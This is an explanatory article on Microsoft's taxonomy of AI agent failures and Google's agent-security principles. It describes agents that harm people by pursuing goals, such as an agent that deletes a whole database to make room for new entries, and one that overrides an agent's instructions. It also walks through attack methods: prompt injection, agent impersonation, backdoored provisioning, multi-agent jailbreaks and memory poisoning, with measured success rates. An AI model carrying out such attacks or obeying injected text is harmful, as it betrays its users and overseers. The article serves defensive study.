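# Microsoft's taxonomy of AI agent failures and Google's principles for agent security

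## AI agents and the two publications

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, plans steps and carries them out with tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as querying a database or sending an email. Companies use agents to write software and, increasingly, for work in healthcare and finance. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text, an agent can mistakenly send a confidential file to the wrong person, and the user may not find out until much later.

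In the spring of 2025, Microsoft and Google, which both build AI agents, each published a document about agent failures. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, catalogues the ways agents go wrong. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) sets out principles for building agents that stay under human control. Neither document is easy to follow without some idea of an agent's parts and how it handles a request.

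### One email, step by step

The industry has not agreed on what counts as an agent. Bryan and colleagues started from a World Economic Forum definition, "autonomous systems that sense and act upon their environment to achieve goals", and broke it down into five abilities: making decisions autonomously, observing an environment, changing that environment, remembering, and collaborating with other agents. An agent may have some or all of these. Díaz and colleagues described an agent part by part, roughly in the order a request passes through it, which is an easier introduction.

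Suppose a supplier has written to ask when a payment will arrive, and the recipient tells an email assistant to "answer this email".

The agent first collects its input, which consists of the user's command and contextual data such as the supplier's message, earlier messages in the thread, and perhaps the user's calendar. A plain chatbot works only from what its user typed or pasted into the conversation. The email agent also reads text that a stranger wrote, and it has to treat that text as information about the task and never as orders. Bryan and colleagues distinguish user-driven agents from event-driven ones, which start work without a command when something happens, such as a new email arriving. The user may be away from the screen at the time.

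The application then assembles the prompt, which is the full text the model will process. It contains the user's command, the contextual data and the system instructions, in which the developer states the agent's purpose, abilities and limits. A plain chatbot also has system instructions, but its prompt includes no outside material. If the reply depends on company records, the agent can also search a document store and add relevant passages, perhaps from the supplier's contract. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It supplies facts that the model did not learn in training, but it also adds more text whose authors the user may not know.

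The model then plans the task, which might involve finding the invoice, looking up the payment date, drafting a reply and sending it. After each step it reads the result and revises the plan, a process Díaz and colleagues call a reasoning loop. A chatbot writes one answer and stops, so its user has a chance to catch an error before it has any effect. An agent may repeat the loop many times without that check, and in each round a misreading or malicious text can pull the plan away from what the user wanted. Planning is also probabilistic, so the same request can produce different plans at different times. Larger systems add an orchestrator, a component or agent that divides the task and passes the parts to other agents or tools. One agent might search the accounts while another drafts the reply.

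To carry out a step, the model names a tool and fills in its parameters (for an email, the recipient, subject and text), and ordinary software then executes the call. This step, which a plain chatbot lacks, turns generated text into action. Many developers connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools and data. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source previously needed its own custom connection. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes MCP as the de facto standard for these connections.

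The two safeguards for this step are least privilege and human approval. Least privilege means that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The email assistant needs to read the thread, check one invoice and send one reply, but not to empty the mailbox or open the payroll. Human approval, which engineers often call human-in-the-loop, requires the agent to get a person's consent before it acts. The assistant would show the draft and the recipient's address, then wait for a click.

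After sending the reply, the agent may store something for next time, such as the supplier's preferred language. Agent memory is information that the agent stores and retrieves in later steps or sessions. A basic chatbot remembers nothing between conversations, though many commercial chatbots now have some memory. Memory makes an agent more useful, but it also makes errors last longer, because a false or malicious "fact" from one email can influence how the agent handles an unrelated email weeks later.

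In the last step, the application formats the model's output for display in a browser or on a phone. Chatbots do this as well, but the risk is greater with agents because their output may draw on private mail and documents. Díaz and colleagues warn that an application that displays such output without cleaning it first can leak data, for example through a web address that carries private information to an outside server when the browser loads it.

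### Instructions hidden in data

Several of these steps are vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content the agent reads. Microsoft calls this cross-domain prompt injection, or XPIA. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that uses a language model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements. One candidate, who has no access to the system, adds a line of hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

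In the recruitment example, the damage is limited to one undeserved interview. David C points out that when an AI system has tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to them.

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the command from the data in advance so that the database can never execute the data. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and only predicts the next token. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the architecture, in which the user's instructions, the web pages and the emails all enter one sequence of tokens and pass through the same layers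 of the network, with no hard boundary between them.

Developers label the parts of a prompt as user text or tool output, and they train models to give one priority over the other. But these labels have a limited effect. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts this.

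*ASIDE* (2025) proposes a change to model architecture that separates instructions from data more firmly. An ordinary model gives a word the same internal representation whether it occurs in an instruction or in a document. The modified model rotates the representations of data so that the two differ from the start. In tests, models with this change separated instructions from data better, even without dedicated safety training. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the separation as an open research problem and adds that solving it would not be enough. For example, an agent that obeys no outside instructions could still copy a forged account number from an invoice into a payment.

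*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants attempted such attacks about 272,000 times against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a user asked an email assistant about urgent messages, and the attacker tried to make it mark a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

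Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much. But a real attacker can send many emails and needs only one to work, so a rate of 0.5% per attempt is more dangerous than it looks.

Results also depend heavily on the model. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models, including small and older ones, an average of 19.6% of attack runs compromised the agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted all but 8.4% of attacks, yet its score on the users' tasks dropped from 75.0% to 52.6% when injections were present. The strongest models have since become much more resistant. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It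 also reports that on a more general test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

That progress lowers the risk for anyone who can choose the best model, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries give a database programmer. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, and advises developers to limit what a model can do after a successful attack. Microsoft and Google had already reached much the same view in 2025.

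### A catalogue and a set of principles

Microsoft's document comes from its AI Red Team. A red team is a group that attacks its own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Pete Bryan led the work on the taxonomy and Giorgio Severi led its case study, an attack on an email assistant's memory. More than two dozen people signed the paper.

Microsoft's team used failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the distinct ways a system can go wrong, with the causes and effects of each. The team began with what it had found while attacking Microsoft's own agents, refined the list with research, security and product groups across the company, and then interviewed outside developers of agents. It also considered systems that did not yet exist, so the catalogue includes both failures that testers had produced and failures they expected. Microsoft later called the first version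 "largely forward-looking", and an entry in it does not prove that the failure had already happened to anyone.

Microsoft named three audiences for the taxonomy in its announcement. Engineers can use it while designing an agent, security and safety specialists can use it to plan tests before launch, and governance and risk staff can use it as an overview. The taxonomy sorts failures by whether they concern security or safety, and by whether they are new with agents or already known from other AI systems.

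Google's paper is a shorter introduction for developers of agent products and for executives, written by Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive. It includes lists of questions that teams can ask about their own designs. They name two main risks, harmful or unintended actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, and respond with three principles: agents need defined human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. The paper contains no experiments. In the abstract, Díaz and Olive call the framework "aspirational" and describe it as Google's current thinking and the direction of its efforts. Google was already applying parts of the approach, but the paper does not establish that any particular Google product meets the principles.

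The two texts therefore need to be judged differently. Microsoft's taxonomy is wrong if it omits failures that occur or includes many that never do. Google's principles can be sound even if Google's own products don't follow them.

Microsoft had drawn up lists of this sort before. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, described 17 failures. Eleven were intentional, meaning that an attacker causes them, for example by contaminating the training data. The other six were unintentional, such as when a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not want. The list was meant to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, and Microsoft changed its own software development process to take account of it.

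A year later, Microsoft released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix for security analysts, together with the American research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations. MITRE lists IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and Airbus among them. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reports that the matrix was a response to a survey in which 25 of 28 businesses said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The matrix arranges attackers' techniques in the format of ATT&CK, a framework that analysts already used for attacks on ordinary computer networks. It has since grown into MITRE ATLAS. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, first author of the 2019 list, also co-wrote the agent taxonomy.

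Microsoft published version 1.0 of its taxonomy of AI agent failures on 24 April 2025, and Google's paper on agent security followed in May. Microsoft released version 2.0 on 4 June 2026, after its red team had spent twelve months attacking agents already in use.

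## How Microsoft sorts agent failures, and the ten it calls new

The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy contains 27 failure modes. Bryan and colleagues classify ten as new with agents and the other 17 as known problems that agents make worse. They also classify each of the 27 as either a security failure or a safety failure.

### How the team compiled the list

Reliability engineers developed failure mode and effects analysis in the late 1950s to study malfunctions in military equipment. The analyst works through a system part by part. For an aircraft, one entry might be landing gear that does not extend, with a hydraulic leak as the cause and a belly landing as the effect. Some versions also score how severe each failure is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect, so that engineers can fix the most dangerous ones first.

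Bryan and colleagues listed the five abilities from their definition of an agent, such as memory and collaboration, as an aircraft engineer would list components, and expected failures to arise in each. The environment that an agent observes and changes can be a computer, a meeting or a laboratory. An agent with more of these abilities can fail in more ways. For example, a program that sorts one person's mail into folders does not collaborate with other agents, so failures between agents cannot affect it.

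Besides user-driven and event-driven agents, the team described six other types. A declarative agent follows a path the user has set, while an evaluative agent receives a goal and finds its own path. A user-collaborative agent works alongside the user and may ask for the next step. In a hierarchical multi-agent system, an orchestrator gives tasks to the agents below it. Collaborative agents are often of equal rank and try to agree on what to do. Distributive systems spread the agents over separate networks or machines, as in a swarm of drones.

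One system can combine several types. In the team's example, a group of agents investigates security alerts. Separate agents watch threat intelligence, individual computers and malware, and they start automatically when one of their tools reports something. They keep a record of incidents to connect related alerts, and they put their results in a queue for human analysts. If these agents failed, the analysts might never hear of a real break-in.

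The team attacked existing agents, read their code, and examined their threat models, which set out who might attack a system and how. For systems that did not exist yet, the team talked to researchers designing them and read published research.

The paper places the interviews with outside developers at the start of this work, while Microsoft's launch announcement places them at the end, after the attacks on its own agents. The order matters because the entries don't include their origins, so a reader cannot tell whether testers made a running system fail that way or someone suggested in an interview that it might. The team illustrated the entries with sample scenarios but gave no scores for likelihood or severity, so engineers have to work out what to fix first for each system.

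Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) suggest a stricter rule in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. Their framework, from Singapore's government technology agency and a Singaporean university, helps organisations list the risks their agents pose. They advise keeping a risk on the list only if academic research or an industry case supports it. That rule makes the list shorter and better supported, but it can leave out a failure until it has happened to someone. Microsoft's team accepted more speculation because it wanted developers to consider failures during design, when changes are easier.

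### Security or safety, novel or existing

Bryan and colleagues define a security failure as one that causes a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the agentic system. Siva Kumar and colleagues defined these terms in Microsoft's 2019 list. Confidentiality means that only authorised parties can access the system's components, integrity means that only they can modify the system, and availability means that they can use it. For example, an attacker who changes what an agent is trying to do violates its integrity.

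A safety failure affects the responsible implementation of AI and typically harms users or society. The team's example is a built-in bias that gives one group of users worse service than the rest. The team based its idea of responsible AI on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, the company's rules for AI products.

In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues sorted failures by whether an attacker had caused them on purpose. The 2025 definitions sort them by the kind of damage instead, so an accident can count as a security failure.

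A novel failure is unique to agents, and no one has observed it in other generative AI, such as a plain chatbot. One example is a breakdown in communication between two agents. An existing failure can also occur in other AI systems, but it matters more in agents because it is more likely or does more damage. Examples include hallucination, in which a model presents false information as fact, and bias.

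The two distinctions together give four groups:

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | **6:** agent compromise; agent injection; agent impersonation; agent provisioning poisoning; agent flow manipulation; multi-agent jailbreaks | **4:** intra-agent Responsible AI issues; harms of allocation in multi-user scenarios; organisational knowledge loss; prioritisation leading to user safety issues |
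| **Existing** | **10:** cross-domain prompt injection (XPIA); memory poisoning and theft; targeted knowledge base poisoning; function compromise and malicious functions; human-in-the-loop bypass; excessive agency; incorrect permissions; insufficient isolation; loss of data provenance; resource exhaustion | **7:** hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions; bias amplification; parasocial relationships; user impersonation; insufficient transparency and accountability; insufficient intelligibility for meaningful consent |

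Bryan and colleagues leave out weaknesses that agents inherit from the models inside them, unless the agent adds something new to the problem. A company that tested only for the 27 failures would therefore still need its ordinary tests of the model. They also say that the list is not exhaustive and that not every entry applies to every system. In its launch announcement, Microsoft called the taxonomy "a first iteration" and invited contributions.

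### Eight effects

The team then described what the failures can lead to. It named eight effects:

- Agent misalignment: the agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want, because of an attack or because of flaws in its data or model.
- Agent action abuse: an attacker uses the agent's ability to act for a malicious task.
- Agent denial of service: the agent can no longer do its job, or does it so badly that it is useless.
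- Incorrect decision-making: the user or the agent makes a wrong decision because the information or the reasoning behind it was flawed.
- User trust erosion: users lose trust in a system or an organisation and deal with it differently afterwards.
- Impact outside the intended environment: the agent affects something beyond the boundaries that its creator or user set, for better or worse.
- User harm: the agent's actions or output hurt the user, physically or psychologically.
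- Knowledge loss: a person, an organisation or society loses knowledge or skills.

Misalignment and action abuse are easy to confuse. A misaligned agent has a different purpose from the one its owner gave it. In action abuse, the agent keeps its original purpose but also serves the attacker's. For example, an email assistant might answer a supplier correctly and also send the company's payment schedule to a stranger. Action abuse is harder to notice because the user still gets the work they asked for.

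The effects are less useful for telling failures apart. Bryan and colleagues assign effects only to the ten novel failures, and all six novel security failures have the same ones: misalignment, action abuse, denial of service, incorrect decisions, loss of trust and user harm. None of the 27 entries lists an impact outside the intended environment as an effect, even though an agent escaping its boundaries is an obvious worry.

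### Six new security failures

All six new security failures concern systems with more than one agent. Most of them exploit agents' trust in one another or in the software that connects them.

In agent compromise, an attacker takes over an existing agent in the system by giving it new instructions or replacing its model with one the attacker controls. The agent's guardrails, the rules that limit its behaviour, no longer hold. It may then bypass security checks, including those run by other agents, and alter or steal the data that agents pass to one another. In Bryan and colleagues' example, an attacker changes the instructions of the first agent in a system so that it rejects all future requests, including the next user's legitimate one.

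The scenario works only if one user's conversation can change how the agent treats everyone else. An agent that starts each session with fresh instructions would refuse only the attacker. But some agents can rewrite their own instructions. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on an internal platform where more than 100 agents worked on behalf of different people, posting in forums, sending messages and trading goods. The testers registered three fake agents with official-sounding names, which contacted other agents about an invented audit. One of those agents ran a function that added the testers' text to its system instructions without its owner's knowledge. One case on a test platform is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that agent compromise can happen.

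In agent injection, an attacker adds a malicious agent to the system. The name is easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which the attacker inserts text into a document. In one scenario, the attacker gains access to the code that defines the system and adds an agent that reveals restricted data when asked a specially prepared question. In another, the attacker adds ten agents that always vote the same way to a system that decides by consensus. If the system had nine other agents, the ten would outvote them every time, and the attacker would not have to compromise any of the nine.

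These scenarios require different amounts of access. Someone who can edit a system's source code can do a lot of damage without adding an agent. The consensus attack is more worrying where outsiders can add agents freely. The three fake agents in the Microsoft Research test needed only ordinary registration. Each named the other two as able to confirm the audit, so an agent that tried to check the story was asking the attacker. One agent received messages from all three within eight seconds and replied with the names of five conversation partners and a summary of each conversation. Other agents refused, and one of them noted that agreement among several agents is not a credential.

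Agent impersonation also involves a new malicious agent, but this one poses as an agent the others already know. In the scenario, the system has a security agent, and the attacker adds a second agent with the same name. When the workflow calls for the security agent, the impostor gets the task because the system recognises agents by name alone. Bryan and colleagues expect less damage from this than from agent compromise, but they don't give a reason. That ranking is doubtful in some cases. For example, an impostor posing as the malware specialist in the alert-investigation system could report every infected file as clean.

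Large systems often create new agents automatically, which engineers call provisioning. In agent provisioning poisoning, an attacker tampers with that process. In Microsoft's scenario, the attacker adds a step that appends text to the system instructions of each new agent. The text acts as a backdoor that makes the agents perform certain actions only when a user's request contains a particular pattern. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor, because they would trigger it only if they happened to include the pattern. Deleting a suspicious agent would not help either, because the same process would add the text to its replacement.

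Agent flow manipulation changes the order in which agents work. An attacker may use a prompt, the network or the framework (the software that runs the agents) to cut the sequence short, redirect it or add steps. In the team's scenario, the attacker's request leads one agent to end its output with a word that the framework treats as a command to stop, so the system halts early and its result changes. The effect depends on which steps are missing. The attacker gains little if the remaining agents would only have tidied up the wording, but if one of them would have checked for confidential data, the attacker avoids that check without having to trick the agent.

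The last of the six, the multi-agent jailbreak, gets past a common filter. A jailbreak is text that causes a model to bypass its guardrails, and the usual defence is to block known jailbreaks in what users write. In a multi-agent system, the complete jailbreak may never appear in the user's request. The attacker works out how the agents transform one another's messages, then writes a harmless-looking request that causes the second-to-last agent to produce the jailbreak for the last one. This takes considerable knowledge of the system. An obvious countermeasure is to filter messages between agents as well, though each extra check adds delay and expense.

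The entries overlap. The main result of a multi-agent jailbreak is agent compromise, and Bryan and colleagues give agent injection and provisioning poisoning the same impact as agent compromise. The six are mostly different ways into a system, with much the same consequences once the attacker is inside. This division is less helpful for estimating damage, but it is reasonable for a developer because each entry leads to a concrete question, such as who may add an agent or how agents prove their identity.

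*AgentDoG* (2026), which presents a system for diagnosing unsafe agent behaviour, avoids the overlap by classifying the source of a risk, the failure and the real-world harm separately. The tampered provisioning process would be the source, the agent's unsafe action the failure, and the leak of customer data the harm. However, every incident then needs three labels, and investigators may know the harm long before they find the source.

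Multi-agent attacks also have less published evidence than others. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and looked more closely at 22 that tested attacks and published materials such as code or data. Those tests concentrated on prompts and reasoning, memory, and tools, mostly in single-agent systems, and gave less attention to complex multi-agent attacks. Baek and colleagues caution that this describes the studies they selected, not all research. Still, it means Microsoft's new security failures fall largely in an area where outsiders have had few chances to confirm or refute them.

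### Four new safety failures

The four novel safety failures don't require an attacker. An agent can cause them while doing exactly what its developers built it to do.

Agents in a multi-agent system may send one another offensive or other harmful material that users were not meant to see. Bryan and colleagues call this "intra-agent Responsible AI issues", although the messages pass between agents, not within one. In their scenario, a user reads each agent's raw output to understand how the system reached a decision, and finds harmful language that no filter removed. The user sees it because the system was made open to inspection. Developers could filter the logs, but anyone who later investigated the decision would have an incomplete record.

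Unfair allocation among users arises when an agent has to balance competing interests without being told how, so its decisions reflect the language model's biases. In the example scenario, an agent manages the calendars of employees around the world. Without rules about whose time matters, it favours those in the United States, and their colleagues elsewhere get worse working hours. Any single meeting at an inconvenient hour would look like bad luck, so the company would have to compare many meetings across offices to discover the pattern. A developer can prevent much of this by setting explicit priorities, for instance by rotating the inconvenient hours.

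Organisational knowledge loss occurs when a company hands so much work to agents that its people forget how to do it. In the scenario, an agent keeps a company's financial records until the agent's provider goes out of business. The company loses access, and nobody there knows how to produce the accounts or how the agent did it. Bryan and colleagues add that working relationships can suffer when agents attend meetings in people's place, and that worry about losing the agent could keep a company from changing suppliers.

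This entry fits poorly with the rest of the method. The agent in the scenario made no mistake, and its reliability was probably one reason the staff stopped learning the work. The problem develops over years inside the organisation, so a red team that attacks the agent before launch cannot find it. The countermeasures are mostly managerial, such as keeping written procedures and having people occasionally do the work by hand.

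The most serious of the four is putting the goal before people's safety. An agent with wide autonomy may pursue its objective at the expense of users or other systems unless its developers have built in firm limits. Bryan and colleagues give two scenarios in which the instructions leave out something any human employee would take for granted. In one, an agent told to add new entries to a nearly full database makes room by deleting all the existing entries. In the other, an agent running laboratory experiments to produce a harmful compound goes ahead while people are in the room.

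### Entries that fit more than one group

Several of the new failures closely resemble problems in older software. An impostor agent with a familiar name works much like an email with a forged sender. Provisioning poisoning resembles an attack on a software company's build process that puts the same malicious code in every copy of the program. Its hidden trigger also has a precedent in AI. In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues described a classifier of American street signs that misclassified stop signs as speed limits only when the stop signs had a particular sticker on them. Flow manipulation, like SQL injection, depends on a system that treats data as a command.

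Microsoft Research itself names a traditional counterpart for each of the four attacks in its network test, and compares the three fake agents to a Sybil attack, in which one person uses many false identities to create the appearance of agreement. Microsoft also compared one of the categories it added in 2026 to the confused deputy problem, in which someone without access to a system tricks a program that has access into using it for them.

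Most of these comparisons don't contradict the definition of novel, because it compares agents only with other generative AI, not with earlier computing in general. A lone chatbot, for example, has no fellow agents that an attacker could impersonate. The novel entries are therefore a useful list of what to add to the test plan for someone who has only tested chatbots, though a network security specialist will find much of it familiar. The means of attack have also changed, since an attack can be a sentence of plain English at the end of an agent's instructions, which a scanner that looks for malicious code would not flag.

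Two of the safety entries are harder to defend as novel. An agent that empties a database to make room for new entries makes the same mistake as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it is rewarded only for moving a box. Siva Kumar and colleagues gave the robot as an example of harmful side effects in 2019. The failure can still count as novel because the robot did not use generative AI, but it also counts as existing because it can occur in other AI systems. Bryan and colleagues call the other entry, organisational knowledge loss, a subset of overreliance, which can also occur with an ordinary chatbot.

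The boundary between security and safety causes more trouble. The team treats the database scenario, which has no attacker, as a safety failure. But the old entries are gone, which is a loss of integrity and availability, and the definition of security does not require an attacker. Treating the database as part of the agent's surroundings, and not of the agentic system itself, would keep the scenario out of security, but it would also exclude the theft of customer data from the same database, which the team cannot have intended. The team classes excessive agency, in which an agent goes further than anyone expected, as a security failure, although it needs no attacker and can easily hurt people. All six novel security failures also have user harm among their effects, which is the usual sign of a safety failure.

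Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, would settle such cases by intent, as Microsoft did in 2019. They use "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attacks, because the two require different defences. Their example is a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to detect accidental changes. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum too, so protecting against attacks requires a code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

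The database deletion is clearly a safety failure by this rule, and so is excessive agency when nobody provoked it. But the rule is hard to apply before intent is known. A company that discovers its agent has sent confidential files to a stranger can see immediately that confidentiality was lost, but may not know for weeks whether someone planned it. Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that safety and security failures can cause each other. An attacker who takes control of a self-driving car can make it crash, and attackers can exploit a flaw that nobody intended, such as a model's excessive trust in what it reads.

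Khoo and colleagues apply the distinction between safety and security less strictly. They use it only to help find risks, and warn against treating it as a rigid principle. They first record how a system fails, whether through the agent's own shortcomings, outside manipulation or a faulty tool, and then record every kind of harm the failure could cause. Prompt injection through malicious websites, for example, counts as both a security risk and a safety risk. Baek and colleagues also allow several labels for each threat, because an attack may enter through a tool, remain in memory and cause an unauthorised action much later.

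Allowing several labels works better for agents. In another Microsoft Research test, one message passed through six agents, each of which disclosed private data and forwarded the message to the next. It kept circulating for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 calls to language models, which the agents' owners paid for. The owners lost confidentiality, and the agents may have had no budget left for other tasks, which is a loss of availability. Resource exhaustion covers part of this and agent compromise another part, but none of the 27 entries describes a failure that spreads from agent to agent by itself.

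Putting an entry in a debatable column does little harm if a team uses the taxonomy as a checklist. It can do more harm if a company gives the security column to one department and the safety column to another. The department responsible for backups might then never consider the risk of an agent deleting records by accident.

The novel label does not indicate urgency either. In *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (Lemos, 2025), Pete Bryan, who led the taxonomy, named agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, bypassing human approval, and memory poisoning as the failures he considered the more immediate challenges. Only agent compromise is among the ten novel failures. The taxonomy classes memory poisoning as an existing failure, though Bryan described it as relatively simple to carry out, persistent, and difficult to detect.

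## Known AI failures that agents make worse

The other 17 entries in Microsoft's taxonomy are problems that chatbots and other AI systems already had. Bryan and colleagues explain why an agent raises the risk of each. Often the reason is autonomy. The model makes the same mistake as before, but now it has tools, and nobody checks the result before it takes effect. They call indirect prompt injection "potentially the most significant failure mode" because it threatens every system that takes in outside data and can set off other failures.

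### Hostile content and an agent that can act

In Microsoft's scenario for indirect prompt injection, an attacker adds a document to the store that an agent searches for background material. The document contains an instruction to send all documents to the attacker's address. Each time the agent retrieves the document, it adds that step to its plan, so the leak continues until someone finds the document. A chatbot with no email tool would probably just give a strange answer after reading the same text.

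The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. In the system card (safety report) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September 2026, Anthropic explains that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Any agent that can read private data and act for its user is a possible target. The American standards institute NIST calls the attack agent hijacking, which describes the result better than Microsoft's abbreviation, XPIA.

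A poisoned knowledge base can do damage without containing any instructions. In the team's scenario, an agent helps with performance reviews and reads a store of feedback from coworkers. The store has weak access controls, so an employee adds a lot of praise for themselves and gets a better review than they deserve. The agent has summarised the feedback, just as its developers wanted. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not flag a sentence such as "always meets deadlines". Agents make this worse because they tend to draw on more stores than a chatbot does, and each store needs someone to control who can write to it.

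In a tool compromise, an attacker changes the software that the agent calls. (The taxonomy's overview calls this "function compromise and malicious functions", and its detailed description calls it "tool compromise".) In the taxonomy's scenario, a plugin sends documents to an outside service, and an attacker with access to the plugin's code replaces the service's address with their own. The documents then go to the attacker even though the model picks the right tool and fills in the right parameters. A compromised tool can also return text with new instructions, and the attack then continues as a prompt injection. Microsoft reports that poisoning of tools connected through MCP went from a theoretical risk to a live one in 2025.

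Memory poisoning works on similar lines, except that the hostile content stays in the agent's own memory and affects later tasks.

### How often injection succeeds on current agents

Microsoft's red team found, over a year of attacks on deployed agents, that injection through outside content was still the most reliable way in. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites where criminals had hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency payments. These pages show that attackers consider agents worth targeting, but not how many agents have paid.

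The best measurements come from tests. Gray Swan, which ran the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, has collected about 1,800 attacks from its public competitions into a benchmark for coding, tool-using and screen-controlling agents. Anthropic reported results on it for Fable 5.1 and other models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results on it. Anthropic also ran a harder test in which Shade, an automated attacker that refines its attacks, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It ran this test with and without probes, which inspect tool outputs and flag apparent injected instructions before the model acts on them.

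| Model | Benchmark: attacker succeeds within 15 attempts | Shade: scenarios broken, of 40 | Shade with probes: scenarios broken, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 7 | 5 |

In coding tasks, the benchmark attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts, yet Shade succeeded in most of the coding scenarios. The results differ because the benchmark replays a fixed collection of attacks, while Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls this setup deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts increase the chance that someone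 notices. That argument is fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a popular coding agent, since anyone can buy access to one and practise on it unobserved.

Even in the best benchmark result, a single attack attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeds about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, the email to a thousand inboxes would compromise one agent on average. This is a rough estimate, because the rate is an average over many different attacks and tasks, and Anthropic measured it without the probes it uses in many of its products.

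The figures also go out of date quickly. Opus 5's benchmark rate was 2.0% in the earlier report by The Decoder and 4.8% by September. In between, Anthropic dropped some older models from its comparison, which allowed it to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Rates from different editions of the benchmark are therefore hard to compare. Fable 5.1 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.

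How often attacks succeed depends on what the agent is doing. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and within 200 attempts the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 is also most vulnerable when controlling a screen, with a success rate of 4.1% within 15 attempts, while none of the benchmark attacks on its use of other tools worked. Across all the models in Dziemian and colleagues' competition, however, attackers did best against tool-using agents, succeeding in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for screen control and 2.5% for coding. Figures from coding tests are therefore a poor guide to the risk of letting an agent click through web pages.

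A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Sonnet 5 resisted Shade far better than Fable 5.1, and Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link, which could have been due to chance, between a model's scores on hard science questions and its resistance to attacks. Their results also suggest the models share a weakness. The few attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One attack template, which presents the situation to the model as a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

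### Too much access

An injected instruction can only do what the agent's access allows. Five of the existing failures concern that access, and some of them can happen without an attacker.

Bryan and colleagues use "incorrect permissions" for an agent that can see or do more than its user can. In their scenario, an agent reads sensitive HR data and gives employees task lists based on it. Employees are allowed to see the tasks but not the data, but one of them words a request so that the agent returns both. The designers had relied on the model to withhold the data, but a model that can read the data can also repeat it. The problem grows with several agents, because one agent may pass on what another was allowed to read.

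Loss of data provenance can expose classified data even when nobody tricks the system. Suppose a system labels classified data so that a filter can block it from the final output. If the labels are lost when one agent passes the data to another, the filter doesn't detect it, and the system shows the user classified material while explaining its decision. Each agent may have worked correctly, so testing the agents individually would miss this failure in the handover.

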